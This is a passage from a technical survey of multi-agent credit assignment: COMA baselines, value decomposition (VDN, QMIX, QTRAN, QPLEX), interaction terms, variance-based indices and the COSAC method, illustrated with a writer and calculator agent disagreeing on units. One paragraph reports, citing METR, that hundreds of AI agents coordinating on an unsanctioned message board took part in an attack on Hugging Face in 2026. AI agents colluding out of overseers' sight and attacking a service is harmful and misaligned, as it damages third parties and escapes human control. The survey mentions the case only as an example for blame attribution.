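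The baseline with the least noise isn't necessarily the right one for assigning blame. Kuba and colleagues give an example of an agent with three actions worth 2, 1 and 100, which it takes 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. COMA's baseline is 11.7, so the agent's usual action scores −9.7. The least-noise baseline is about 43.7, so the same action scores about −41.7. The variance falls from 1,015 to 673, which is better for training, but it would be strange to conclude that the agent is four times as blameworthy.

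Like the choice of default, the choice of baseline moves the zero point of an agent's scores. This affects any comparison between two agents, but not how one agent's own actions compare with each other.

COMA's zero at least has a clear meaning. An agent scores below zero when its action did worse than its usual behaviour would have done with its teammates acting the same way. A developer could reasonably use this score to check whether an agent did something unusually bad in a particular run. But neither the calculator nor the writer broke a rule, and the calculator's score is twice the writer's only because the calculator, the more flexible of the two, was twice as likely to have made the choice that would have saved the run.

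### An error an agent always makes

The advantage of an agent's usual action shrinks as the agent becomes more consistent. If it takes one action with probability 1, redrawing always gives the same action, so the baseline equals the value of the action it took and the advantage is zero. Foerster and colleagues observed that COMA's updates tend to zero as a policy becomes greedy (always choosing its favourite action), and credited this for its stable training. COMA's agents never became fully deterministic during training because it guaranteed a minimum amount of exploration, which fell from 50% to 2% of each agent's choices over the first 750 episodes.

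The score is zero once an agent has settled on an action. This is useful in training when the action is good, because the agent should stop changing, but the score is also zero when the action is bad. The table shows the same failed run, in which the writer used metric units and the calculator used imperial, as the two agents' habits become more fixed.

| Writer uses metric | Calculator assumes imperial | Team fails | Writer's score | Calculator's score |
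|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 74% | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The team gets worse from row to row while the blame disappears. In the last row, the team fails every time and neither agent receives any blame.

Rare mistakes, by contrast, get large negative scores. The original team also fails in the 2% of runs where the writer uses imperial and the calculator assumes metric. Both agents are then acting unusually, so they score −0.9 and −0.8. In the other mismatch, which occurs in 72% of runs, they score only −0.1 and −0.2. A developer who fixed the failures with the most negative scores first would start with the rare one.

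A deployed team is likely to have consistent errors. If the calculator's prompt tells it to treat every length as feet, it will probably do so in nearly every run. Redrawing its response from the same prompt would then repeat the mistake, so its advantage would be close to zero. To find the error, the developer has to compare the calculator with something other than its usual behaviour, such as a corrected prompt or a written specification, which again means choosing a default.

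## Value decomposition: splitting the team's value into one term per agent

Value decomposition gives each agent its own value function and combines these functions into a prediction of the team's value. The training program adjusts all the functions together until the prediction matches the rewards the team receives. Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines work out a score for each agent from the team's result, but value decomposition never measures what any one agent contributed. Each agent's function takes whatever values make the combined prediction accurate.

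Comparing every joint action takes a lot of computation, and at run time each agent has to choose alone. With one value function per agent, each agent picks its own highest-valued action, so five agents with ten actions each look up 50 values in total instead of 100,000.

### The Individual-Global-Max condition

Choosing separately works only if the separate choices together make up the best joint action. Son and colleagues, who introduced a method called QTRAN in 2019, named this requirement the Individual-Global-Max condition, or IGM:

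argmax_a Q(h, a) = (argmax Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(h_n, a_n))

Here h_i is the history of what agent i has seen and done, h is all the agents' histories together, Q is the team's value and Q_i is agent i's value function. "Argmax" means the action with the highest value.

IGM only concerns which action ranks highest. It doesn't require the agents' values to reflect how much better that action is, or how much each agent contributed. The methods guarantee IGM in different ways, most of which prevent them from representing some team values.

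### VDN and QMIX

Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a plain sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

After each step, the training program adds up the agents' values for the actions they took. It compares the sum with a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action, and adjusts every agent's network to reduce the squared difference.

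A sum is highest when each of its terms is highest, so VDN always satisfies IGM. But it can't represent a case where the effect of one agent's action depends on what another agent does. In the unit-mismatch team, switching the writer from metric to imperial would have to change the sum by the same amount whichever system the calculator assumes. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) notes that the sum is exact only in extreme cases such as fully independent agents, although a poor fit may still lead agents to the right actions.

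QMIX (2018) replaces the sum with a small neural network called a mixing network. The network's weights can't be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, a property called monotonicity. The mixing network also receives the full state of the environment, but the agents need neither the network nor the full state after training.

QMIX can represent some dependence between agents. For example, it can multiply two positive values, so that one agent's improvement is worth more when the other is also doing well. It can't represent cases where an agent's better action depends on what a teammate does.

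### A game that both get wrong

*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui et al., 2025) tested QMIX on a game where two agents each choose A, B or C once and share the reward in the table.

| | Column agent: A | Column agent: B | Column agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent: A** | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| **Row agent: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row agent: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is for both agents to choose A, but A is an agent's worst choice if the other agent doesn't choose it.

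If the training data cover all nine cells equally, VDN rates all three actions the same. Every row and column averages −4, so the best-fitting sum predicts −4 in every cell.

QMIX learned misleading values when trained with agents that mostly chose the actions they valued most highly. It valued A at about −5 for each agent and B and C at 0.1, and it predicted −12 for the cell worth 12. Agents that follow these values choose B or C and earn 0. QMIX's monotonic function needs a single ranking of each agent's actions, and ranking A last fits eight of the nine cells.

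A follow-up method, Weighted QMIX, gives more weight to errors on promising joint actions. Amato reports that some choice of weights always allows the agents to recover the best policy, but the training program has to estimate which joint actions are promising.

Limited observations also restrict value decomposition. *PAC* (Zhou, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022) describes a game with two states that look the same to one agent. The agent's best action is A in one state and B in the other, but its action values depend only on what it observes, so they are the same in both. The mixing network receives the state but can't reverse the agent's ranking of its actions. QMIX gave B the agent's highest value, 0.3, in both states, although B earns 4 in one and −2 in the other when the teammate takes its own highest-valued action.

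If we judged the agent by the 0.3, we would judge it the same whether the run went well or badly. That may be fair, since the agent couldn't tell the two situations apart, but it doesn't help explain the failure.

### QTRAN and QPLEX

QTRAN trains an unrestricted estimate of the team's value alongside the sum of the agents' values. The sum, plus a correction that doesn't depend on the actions, must equal the estimate when every agent takes its highest-valued action and be at least as high for all other joint actions. These conditions guarantee IGM.

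In the game above, QTRAN's conditions hold if each agent values A at 6 and both B and C at 0, with no correction. The sum is then 12 when both agents choose A, which is correct. When only one does, the sum is 6 and the true value is −12, but the conditions allow the sum to be too high. The conditions also hold if each agent values A at 6 and both B and C at 5. Choosing B instead of A looks like a loss of 6 for the agent under the first set of values and a loss of 1 under the second.

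Some researchers have claimed that QTRAN can represent every team value that satisfies IGM. Amato disagrees because the proofs show only that every team value QTRAN can represent satisfies IGM. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection. QTRAN's training only penalises violations of its conditions, so the conditions may not hold exactly.

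QPLEX, published in 2021, does cover the full class. It splits each agent's value into the value of its highest-valued action and a shortfall, which is zero if the agent takes that action and negative otherwise. It multiplies each shortfall by a positive weight that can depend on the whole joint action, then adds up all the terms. Amato points out that common implementations compute these weights from the state alone, without the agents' histories, so they no longer cover the full class when agents have limited observations.

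Baisero and colleagues found a simpler formula for the same class:

Q(h, a) = w(h, a) · f(u_1, …, u_n) + b(h)

Here u_i is agent i's shortfall, and b is the value of the best joint action. The function f is zero when every shortfall is zero and negative otherwise (a sum will do), and w can be any positive number, which may differ between joint actions. The formula implies only that the team falls short of its best exactly when at least one agent does.

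They used it to extend VDN and QMIX, and tested the extended versions in nine StarCraft scenarios with five runs each. These performed about as well as QPLEX or slightly better and trained more stably, even though some used much smaller mixing networks. In the largest battles, the extended VDN needed 138,000 parameters for mixing, compared with 882,000 for QPLEX.

Even the full class cannot represent the unit-mismatch team's values exactly. Baisero and colleagues define IGM for ties by requiring the set of best joint actions to be exactly the set of combinations of the agents' best actions. The unit-mismatch team has two best joint actions, both metric and both imperial. If each agent rates its two options equally, the combinations also include the two mismatches. If either agent prefers one option, the combinations omit at least one of the best joint actions. These methods can at best treat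 one convention as very slightly better than the other.

### Removing the constraint

Hu and colleagues removed QMIX's restriction to non-negative weights to test whether the mixing network needs a constraint. Without the restriction, the network can represent any team value, including those that break IGM.

The network can fit the rewards perfectly while learning useless values for the agents. For example, it could learn to assign high values to an agent's bad actions, which the agent would then choose. Hu and colleagues show that infinitely many perfect fits exist, some of which break IGM, and that training on data from agents acting at random does not favour the fits that satisfy IGM.

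They argue that this changes when agents mostly take their favourite actions, as in ordinary training. For games with a single state and a single best joint action, they prove that perfect fits that break IGM are unstable, so a small disturbance pushes training away from them, while fits that satisfy IGM are stable.

The proof has a problem. According to the theorem, the bad fits are saddle points of the training loss, meaning that the loss decreases in some direction from each of them. But this loss is a weighted average of squared errors, so it can't be negative, and it is zero at a perfect fit. A perfect fit is therefore a minimum and can't be a saddle point.

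The experiments are better evidence. On the game above, the unconstrained network learned all nine rewards correctly, and both agents preferred A. It also outperformed QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks. But in those tasks Hu and colleagues also changed the training target and added a bonus for exploring new situations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the constraint.

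### What a sum assigns to each agent

*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact value each agent gets when the team's value is written as a sum. Its Theorem 1 describes the sum with the smallest average squared error on the training data.

Let m be the average result over all the data, and let m_i(x) be the average result when agent i took action x. If the agents choose independently, the best-fitting sum starts from m and adds the amount by which each agent's action beats it:

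Q(a) = m + [m_1(a_1) − m] + … + [m_n(a_n) − m]

This expression contains one m at the start and subtracts n of them, which leaves −(n − 1)·m to divide among the n agents. An equal division gives

Q_i(x) = m_i(x) − ((n − 1)/n) · m + w_i

The first term evaluates the agent's action. The second is a counterfactual baseline, because it reflects how the team does when every agent, including agent i, follows its usual policy. The last term, w_i, is a residue that can be any number, as long as the residues of all the agents add up to zero, so it doesn't change the sum of the agents' values. It also doesn't change which action the agent chooses, because it is the same for all of that agent's actions.

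The baseline resembles COMA's, with two differences. The first, which Wang and colleagues point out, is the factor (n − 1)/n. If every joint action earns 1, an additive decomposition gives each agent 1/n, while COMA gives each agent 0. The second is that COMA holds the teammates' actions fixed, while m_i(x) averages over them. The decomposition therefore gives an agent the same value for the same action in the same situation, whatever its teammates did in that run.

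The theorem has two conditions:

- The agents must choose independently, and each must have some chance of taking every action.
- Each agent's observation must be enough to identify the true state of the environment.

Wang and colleagues show that dropping either condition would make an exact formula unlikely. A language-model team can easily violate both, because one agent often chooses its message after reading another's and may have read only a summary of the work so far.

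### When a sum fails to converge

The formula describes one round of fitting. In a task with several steps, the target for each step includes the predicted value of the best next joint action, so errors in one round can affect later rounds. If the sum overestimates a bad joint action, the program may pick that action as the best one and include the overestimate in the next round's targets.

Wang and colleagues constructed a task with two agents, two states and two actions per agent. When the data come from agents acting at random and the discount factor is above 0.8, the predicted values grow without limit from any starting point. VDN's values also grew without limit when they trained it on this task.

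Training was stable when the agents mostly took the actions they currently rated highest and explored only 1% or 10% of the time. Wang and colleagues proved that, with little enough exploration, there is at least one set of values that further training leaves unchanged and that leads to the best policy. They also proved that methods covering the full IGM class converge to the best policy from any data that include every joint action, provided that observations identify the state.

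The guarantee for sums doesn't cover whether training will find the good solution. In the unit-mismatch team, if both agents use metric 95% of the time, the best-fitting sum is highest when both use metric, so the team stays there. But if the writer uses imperial 95% of the time and the calculator assumes metric 95% of the time, the sum is highest when both switch, and the team fails again. If the sum were refitted from scratch on each new batch of runs, both agents would then switch back, and could keep switching forever.

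### The additive fit to the unit mismatch

The original team satisfies the theorem's conditions, since the two agents choose independently and there is only one situation. The writer uses metric 90% of the time, the calculator assumes metric 20% of the time, and the team succeeds in 26% of runs, so the baseline is half of 0.26, or 0.13. With the residues set to zero, the values are:

- writer, metric: 0.2 − 0.13 = 0.07
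- writer, imperial: 0.8 − 0.13 = 0.67
- calculator, metric: 0.9 − 0.13 = 0.77
- calculator, imperial: 0.1 − 0.13 = −0.03

The next table adds these up for each joint action. The last column gives the best fit any monotonic function could achieve on the same data, so QMIX could not do better.

| Writer | Calculator | Share of runs | True reward | Best-fitting sum | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
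| metric | metric | 18% | 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| metric | imperial | 72% | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| imperial | metric | 2% | 0 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| imperial | imperial | 8% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

For the failed run, the sum is 0.04, close to the true reward of 0. It is far off when the writer uses imperial and the calculator assumes metric. The true reward is again 0, but the sum is 1.44, which is more than the team can ever earn. This error adds little to the fitting loss because the case occurs in only 2% of runs.

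In the failed run, both agents took the action with the lower value. The writer would have gained 0.60 by using imperial, and the calculator would have gained 0.80 by assuming metric. A developer who treated these numbers as blame would conclude that both agents were at fault, the calculator more than the writer. But, as with difference rewards, changing both actions at once would make the team fail again. The best monotonic fit leads to the same mistake, because it also ranks imperial higher for the writer and metric higher for the calculator.

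The cause is an interaction term, a part of the outcome that comes from the combination of actions and not from either action alone. A sum of per-agent terms cannot represent it.

### Reading the values as blame

The residue makes direct comparisons between two agents' values meaningless. In the failed run, the writer's value is 0.07 and the calculator's is −0.03, so the calculator looks slightly worse. Adding 0.5 to all the calculator's values and subtracting 0.5 from all the writer's changes the writer's value to −0.43 and the calculator's to 0.47, so the writer now looks much worse. Both versions fit the data equally well and lead the agents to the same choices.

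A developer could remove the residue by subtracting each agent's average value from its values, which gives −0.06 for the writer and −0.16 for the calculator in the failed run. But the average is another choice of baseline and, like COMA's, it gives zero to an agent that always makes the same mistake.

These scores also depend on the agents' habits but not on the rest of the run. The writer gets −0.06 for using metric whether the calculator assumes metric and the team succeeds or assumes imperial and the team fails.

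With QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX, even the size of the gap between an agent's own actions has no fixed meaning. Baisero and colleagues call the agents' functions utilities rather than values because they only rank the actions and don't estimate expected reward. In the game with rewards of 12, −12 and 0, if both agents choose B, the team falls 12 short of its best. Under the formula for the full class, the row agent's shortfall could be −1 and the column agent's −3, each with a weight of 3. With the same weights, the shortfalls could also be −3 and −1, so either agent can appear three times as much at fault as the other.

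The unconstrained network that Hu and colleagues trained on this game shows how arbitrary per-agent values can be. It valued A at 8.1 for the row agent and 7.4 for the column agent, which adds up to 15.5 for a joint action worth 12. The two agents have identical roles in the game, so the difference between 8.1 and 7.4 can't reflect a difference in what they contributed.

Sums at least keep the units of the reward, but they can miss a failure. Suppose the writer and the calculator each choose metric or imperial at random with equal probability, and the team succeeds only when their choices match. Whatever either agent does, the team succeeds half the time, so every action has the same average result and the best-fitting sum gives each one a value of 0.25. According to the sum, neither agent can gain by switching, so neither gets any blame, even though either one could have prevented any of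 the failures by switching alone.

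## What additivity assumes, and how interactions between agents break it

The additive fit assigned no blame in that last team because the outcome depended entirely on how the two choices combined. Additivity assumes that the team's value is a sum of terms that each depend on only one agent, with no effect from how their choices combine.

VDN needs additivity to learn the team's value accurately, although its agents may still choose well when the assumption is false.

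Difference rewards and COMA's advantages don't need additivity for training, and a program can compute them for any team reward. They need additivity only if the agents' scores are supposed to add up to the team's loss, which people assume when they read the scores as shares of the blame.

### Why two agents' scores don't add up

Suppose two agents took actions a1 and a2, and their default actions are c1 and c2. Their difference rewards are

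D_1 = R(a1, a2) − R(c1, a2)

D_2 = R(a1, a2) − R(a1, c2)

The team's loss is R(a) − R(c), the reward it received minus the reward it would have received if both agents had taken their defaults. Adding the two scores and subtracting this loss leaves

I = R(a1, a2) − R(c1, a2) − R(a1, c2) + R(c1, c2)

and therefore

R(a) − R(c) = D_1 + D_2 − I

The interaction term I measures how much the effect of agent 1's action changes when agent 2 switches from its default to its real action. If the reward is a sum of one term per agent, agent 1's action has the same effect either way, so I is zero. When I is not zero, D_1 and D_2 each include all of it, so adding them counts it twice and the formula has to subtract it once.

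In larger teams, adding the scores counts a three-way interaction three times. When three rovers observe a site that is worth 12 and needs all three, each rover's difference reward is 12, so the scores add up to 36.

### Faults that count twice or not at all

Suppose a drafter makes an error and a reviewer misses it. Replacing either agent's action with its default, a correct draft or a careful review, would have saved the run. Suppose instead that one agent cites a retracted study, another leaves out a section the client asked for, and the client rejects any report with either fault. Correcting only one fault would not have prevented the rejection.

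| | Reward in the run | First agent corrected | Second agent corrected | Both corrected | Scores | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error and missed review** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 and −1 | −1 |
| **Two fatal errors** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

The team lost 1 in both cases, but the scores add up to −2 in the first and 0 in the second. The first pair of scores is still useful, because it correctly shows that either repair alone would have worked. The second pair is more dangerous, because a developer who tried each repair alone would see no improvement and might discard both, although the team needs both.

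The second problem gets worse as more agents contribute to the same outcome. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents that had been using an unsanctioned message board took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If the others would have produced the same outcome with any one agent removed, every agent's difference reward would be zero. METR did not draw this inference, and it may not hold for one coordinator that sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods.

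In the unit-mismatch team, the size of I depends on the defaults. If metric is the default for both agents, the writer already took its default action, so I is 0 and the writer's 0 and the calculator's −1 add up to the loss. If the writer's default is imperial and the calculator's is metric, each agent scores −1. But these defaults don't match each other either, so replacing both actions would have left the reward at 0. The scores then add up to −2 although the loss is 0, and I is −2.

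### How much of an outcome is interaction

The same split works with averages in place of defaults. As in the additive fit, each agent's part is the team's average result when the agent takes its action, minus the team's overall average. The remainder is the interaction.

In the failed run, the team's advantage splits into −0.06 for the writer, −0.16 for the calculator and −0.04 for their interaction. In the rare mismatch, where the writer uses imperial and the calculator assumes metric, the parts are +0.54, +0.64 and −1.44. Both agents there made the choice that usually works better, but the two choices failed in combination.

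The interaction between the writer and the calculator accounts for 30% of the variance in reward between runs. The reward is 1 in 26% of runs, so its variance is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. The writer alone contributes 0.0324 and the calculator alone contributes 0.1024, which leaves 0.0576 for the interaction. Statisticians call this breakdown the functional analysis of variance and the shares Sobol' indices.

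| Writer uses metric | Calculator assumes metric | Writer's share | Calculator's share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 17% | 53% | 30% |
| 95% | 95% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The rule for success is the same in every row, but the interaction share ranges from 10% to 100% because the agents' habits differ. A low share therefore doesn't mean that the agents work independently. In the second row, both agents nearly always follow the same convention, so most of the variation comes from one agent or the other departing from it, which looks like individual error.

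### Estimating the share, and what it costs

If each agent has only a few possible actions and the agents choose independently, ordinary logs are enough to estimate the interaction. A developer can group the runs by the writer's choice and by the calculator's choice, compare the averages, and, after allowing for any randomness in the outcome itself, attribute the remaining variance to interaction.

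With many possible actions, a developer needs designed runs. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) describes two numbers for each input to a system. The first-order index is the share of the variance that the input explains alone. The total index also includes every interaction the input takes part in. A standard design estimates both with N(p + 2) runs, where p is the number of inputs, or here the number of agents:

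1. Draw two independent batches of N joint actions.
2. For each agent, copy the first batch but take that agent's actions from the second.
3. Run the team on all of these and record the rewards.

An agent's total index comes from pairs of runs in which only that agent's action is redrawn. It is half the average squared difference in reward between the two runs, divided by the variance of the reward. In the unit-mismatch team, the writer's choice changes in 18% of pairs, and every change flips the reward between 0 and 1. The writer's total index is therefore 0.09 / 0.1924, or 47%, and the calculator's is 83%.

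These add up to 130%. *Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy* (2025) notes that total indices add up to exactly 100% only when the model is purely additive, and otherwise to more. With two agents, the excess is the interaction share. In larger teams, the excess counts interactions among three or more agents more than once, so subtracting the sum of the first-order indices from 100% is a safer way to find the interaction share.

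Precise estimates require many runs. With N = 100, the standard error of the writer's total index is about 10 percentage points, even if the variance is known exactly. Reducing it to 1 point takes N = 10,000. A team of five agents needs 700 runs when N = 100 and 70,000 when N = 10,000. For a team of p agents, a separate figure for every combination of agents requires 2^p calculations, or 1,024 for ten agents.

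Fitting a statistical model to a limited number of runs, and computing the indices from that model, requires less computation. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) does this with 1,000 runs of a materials-strength model. The accuracy of the indices then depends on the accuracy of the fitted model.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent, which *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) calls a major limitation. Suppose the team reward counts how many of two agents answered correctly, and the second always copies the first. The reward is a sum, but each agent's answer alone explains all of the variance, so the first-order indices add to 200%. This kind of dependence is normal in language-model teams. Extensions for dependent inputs exist, but they lose some of the good properties of the original.

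### Credit for agents that act in turn

*COSAC* proposes a method, also called COSAC, for teams whose agents act in a fixed order and see what earlier agents did. It starts from a sequential version of the aristocrat utility. Agent k's credit is

A_k = E[R | a_1, …, a_k] − E[R | a_1, …, a_(k−1)]

E[R | …] is the average team reward given the listed actions, with later agents responding as they normally would. Agent k's credit is how much this average changed when it acted. COMA keeps the teammates' actions fixed, while this version lets later agents react to a different action by agent k.

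These credits add up to the team's advantage with or without additivity, because each agent's first term cancels the next agent's second term. The interaction goes to the agent that acts later. In the failed run, the writer acts first and gets 0.2 − 0.26 = −0.06. The calculator gets 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, which is its own effect of −0.16 plus the interaction of −0.04. If the calculator had acted first, it would have received −0.16 and the writer −0.1.

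The order in which agents act determines how they share the blame for a failure. Suppose a drafter makes an error in 10% of runs and a reviewer catches 90% of errors. When an error gets through, the drafter's credit is −0.09 and the reviewer's is −0.9. Now suppose two agents each err in 10% of runs, and either error alone makes the team fail. The team normally succeeds 81% of the time, so when both err, the first gets −0.81 and the second gets 0. Neither division is unreasonable, but the reward alone doesn't determine either one.

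### Estimating the credits with one regression

To compute these credits, COSAC needs the average reward for action sequences that the team may never have tried. It estimates these averages by fitting an additive model of the reward to a batch of recorded runs.

The program builds a table with one row per run and one column for every action of every agent, and enters 1 where the agent took that action and 0 elsewhere. It then finds the weight for each column that best predicts the rewards. This is close to the least-squares problem that Wang and colleagues solved for value decomposition, and the weights contain the same arbitrary residue. COSAC therefore uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large weights and so has a single solution:

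φ = (λI + ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹ Ψᵀr

In this formula, Ψ is the table, r is the list of rewards, λ is the size of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix, not the interaction term.

Under the additive model, the terms for earlier agents cancel, and an agent's credit splits into two parts. The direct effect is the weight of the agent's action minus the average weight of the actions it might have taken. The indirect effect is how much its action changes the expected weights of later agents' actions.

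Suppose a planner chooses plan A or plan B equally often, and both plans have the same weight. The coder's expected weight is 0.8 after plan A and 0.2 after plan B. The planner's direct effect is zero, but choosing plan A has an indirect effect of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

To estimate the indirect effect, the program samples new responses from the later agents and scores them with the fitted model. This requires running the language models again but not evaluating the real reward, which matters when the reward requires a slow test or a human judge.

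When the reward isn't additive, the credits are biased. *COSAC*'s error bound has two parts, both of which are zero if the fit is exact. One is how much the model's error changes with the agent's own action. The other is the model's largest error, multiplied by how strongly the agent's action changes what later agents do. The credit of an early agent that strongly influences the rest of the team can therefore be affected by model errors unrelated to its own column.

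In simulated teams with four actions per agent, the estimates were fairly reliable. With 16 agents and an additive reward, COSAC's average squared error was about one-thirtieth that of a shared signal and about half that of C3, which replays the pipeline to measure each agent's effect. In four-agent teams, interactions between pairs increased COSAC's error. But even when these interactions contributed as much variance as the single-agent terms, its error was 0.92, against 1.76 for C3.

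More accurate credit helped training mainly in larger teams. The simulations measured regret, meaning how far a team fell short of the best reward while learning. With two agents, the shared signal had slightly lower regret than COSAC (0.116 against 0.125), but with ten agents COSAC had lower regret (0.102 against 0.125).

### Giving value to pairs

A natural repair for the additive model is to add terms for pairs of agents. Reinforcement learning has done this since the early 2000s with coordination graphs, which draw a line between two agents if the value should depend on their combined actions. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, write the team's value as

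Q(a) = average of f_i(a_i) over agents + average of f_ij(a_i, a_j) over connected pairs

With no connections, this is VDN's sum, up to a scaling factor. Each connection lets the model represent one pair's interaction.

In the experiment, eight agents hunted eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid. Catching a prey earned a reward of 10 and required two neighbouring agents to try at the same time. An agent that tried alone incurred a penalty. Without a penalty, VDN did as well as the coordination graph. At a penalty of 1.5 or more, VDN failed completely because its agents learned to avoid the risk of being penalised. At a penalty of 2, QMIX also scored 0, while the coordination graph that connected every pair of agents succeeded in every run.

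Graphs with fewer connections gave unreliable results. When the agents were connected in a line, a ring or a star, some runs learned nearly the best policy and others scored 0. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early successful catches may have involved unconnected pairs. On StarCraft maps, adding pairs made little difference, so they concluded that those battles probably don't require this kind of coordination.

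Scoring pairs of agents requires far fewer values than scoring every joint action. Eight agents with six actions each have 1,679,616 joint actions but only 28 pairs with 36 combinations each, or 1,008 values. But the agents can no longer choose their actions independently. To find the best joint action, they have to exchange estimates along the graph's connections over several rounds, and this process is guaranteed to converge only if the graph has no loops.

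A designer also has to decide which pairs of agents to connect. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) notes that this often takes knowledge of the task and is difficult when the need for coordination keeps changing, so its method learns the connections. For diagnosis, connecting every pair is safer when there is enough data, because leaving out a connection hides that pair's interaction, which may be the one a developer is looking for.

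### Pair terms in the COSAC regression

COSAC adds pair terms to the regression, with one extra column for every combination of two agents' actions. *COSAC* tests this on a game with the same structure as the unit mismatch. Two agents each choose one of four numbered actions, and the second sees the first's choice. The team gets 1 if both numbers are even or both are odd, and −1 otherwise, plus random noise.

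A model with only a separate term for each agent, fitted to 64 runs, explained 18% of the variance in new runs. Adding pair terms raised this to 64% and reduced the average squared error in the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. The table compares the regret of teams trained with the same number of reward evaluations. In the additive version, the reward is the sum of one term per agent plus noise.

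| Training signal | Additive reward | Pure interaction |
|---|---|---|
| COSAC, separate terms | 0.160 | 0.144 |
| COSAC, with pair terms | 0.183 | 0.084 |
| Shared signal | 0.215 | 0.104 |
| C3 | 0.460 | 0.274 |

When the reward came entirely from the interaction between the agents, the additive version of COSAC did worse than giving both agents the same signal. Splitting credit with the wrong model can therefore be worse than not splitting it. Adding pair terms fixed this, but they hurt when there is no interaction, because the regression has to estimate more weights from the same runs. C3's regret was high partly because its replays used up some of the budget of reward evaluations that the other methods used for training.

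### The language-model experiments

*COSAC* reports two experiments with language models. In the first, four small models (Qwen3-0.6B) answered science questions in turn, each reading the earlier answers and reasoning. The regression needs a short list of actions, so the experiment grouped responses by the answer chosen, A to D or none. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the right answer, COSAC averaged a reward of 0.721 during training and a shared signal averaged 0.663. When the reward was simply the fraction of correct agents, the gap was smaller, and the shared signal had the higher final reward (0.922 against 0.903). The experiment used only ten questions, and each run trained on just one, so these figures measure how fast a team learns one answer.

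In one training run, four agents were asked which material would spread out to fill a larger container, and they answered air, water, water and air. The shared signal was −0.016 for every agent. COSAC gave them +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138, which correctly blames the two that answered water. But the first agent had written that only a solid expands to fill space. It still got positive credit because the regression used only the agents' answers.

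In the second experiment, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser (all Qwen3-1.7B) wrote short Python programs. Only the final program earned a reward, the fraction of unit tests it passed. A separate model converted each agent's text into a list of numbers, which were used to sort similar texts into four to eight groups per agent. The regression used these groups and all their pairwise combinations.

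The average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with a shared signal, so COSAC reduced the shortfall from a perfect score by 61%. This result depends heavily on one task, converting degrees to radians, which produced 81% of the gain. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. Across the ten tasks, COSAC did better on four, tied on two and did worse on four. It also used a learning rate four times higher, to compensate for its smaller credits. The science-question result is more consistent, but neither experiment tested whether the credits identify the agent a human would blame.

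The number of pair terms also grows quickly. Four agents with eight groups each have 32 separate terms and 384 pair terms, but each training step added only 12 runs. The program therefore had to combine data from many steps, which a developer with one failed run can't do.

### What a pair term locates

Suppose a developer has enough runs to fit the pair terms exactly. In the unit-mismatch team with even habits, each agent's separate term is zero, and the pair term is +0.5 when the units match and −0.5 when they don't. This diagnosis is better than the additive fit's because it attributes the failure to the combination of the writer and the calculator.

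The raw pair terms in a coordination graph can look large even when there is no interaction, because moving any amount that depends only on the writer's choice from the writer's term into the pair term doesn't change the predictions. Computing I from the fitted values of the four outcomes avoids this problem, since any amount that depends on only one agent cancels.

But I is the same for both agents, so you can't use it to decide which one to change. Changing either agent's convention alone would have saved the run. Requiring a unit with every length in the message format would also work, and both agents could keep their conventions.

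Data on other pairs can help narrow the choice of which agent to change. If the writer also sends lengths to a cost estimator and a drawing agent, and both assume metric, switching the writer to imperial would fix one pair and break two. Changing the calculator makes more sense in that case because it disrupts less of the team. If the other two agents had assumed imperial, it would have made more sense to leave the calculator alone, even though it made the same assumption in the same failed run.

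## Measures designed to assign blame rather than to train

All the scores described so far come from methods for training agents. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) instead lists the properties a blame score should have and checks which formulas have them.

These measures divide a team's inefficiency among its agents, where inefficiency is the average reward of the best possible team minus the average reward of the actual one. For any group of agents, they also compute how much the team would gain if that group switched to its best policies while everyone else kept their current ones. The best policy replaces the default action, so a designer doesn't have to choose a default.

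The unit-mismatch team succeeds in 26% of runs and could succeed in all of them, so its inefficiency is 0.74. If the writer always used imperial, the team would succeed 80% of the time, a gain of 0.54. If the calculator always assumed metric, the gain would be 0.64. Changing both policies could gain the full 0.74. These figures describe the agents' policies over many runs, not one failure.

In the simplest score, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call marginal contribution, an agent's blame is the amount the team would have gained if that agent alone had switched to its best policy. This is a difference reward with the sign reversed and the best policy as the default. The writer gets 0.54 and the calculator 0.64, for a total of 1.18, which is more than the team's inefficiency.

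### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing a joint payoff avoids this over-counting. It adds the agents to a group one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each agent raises the group's gain when it joins:

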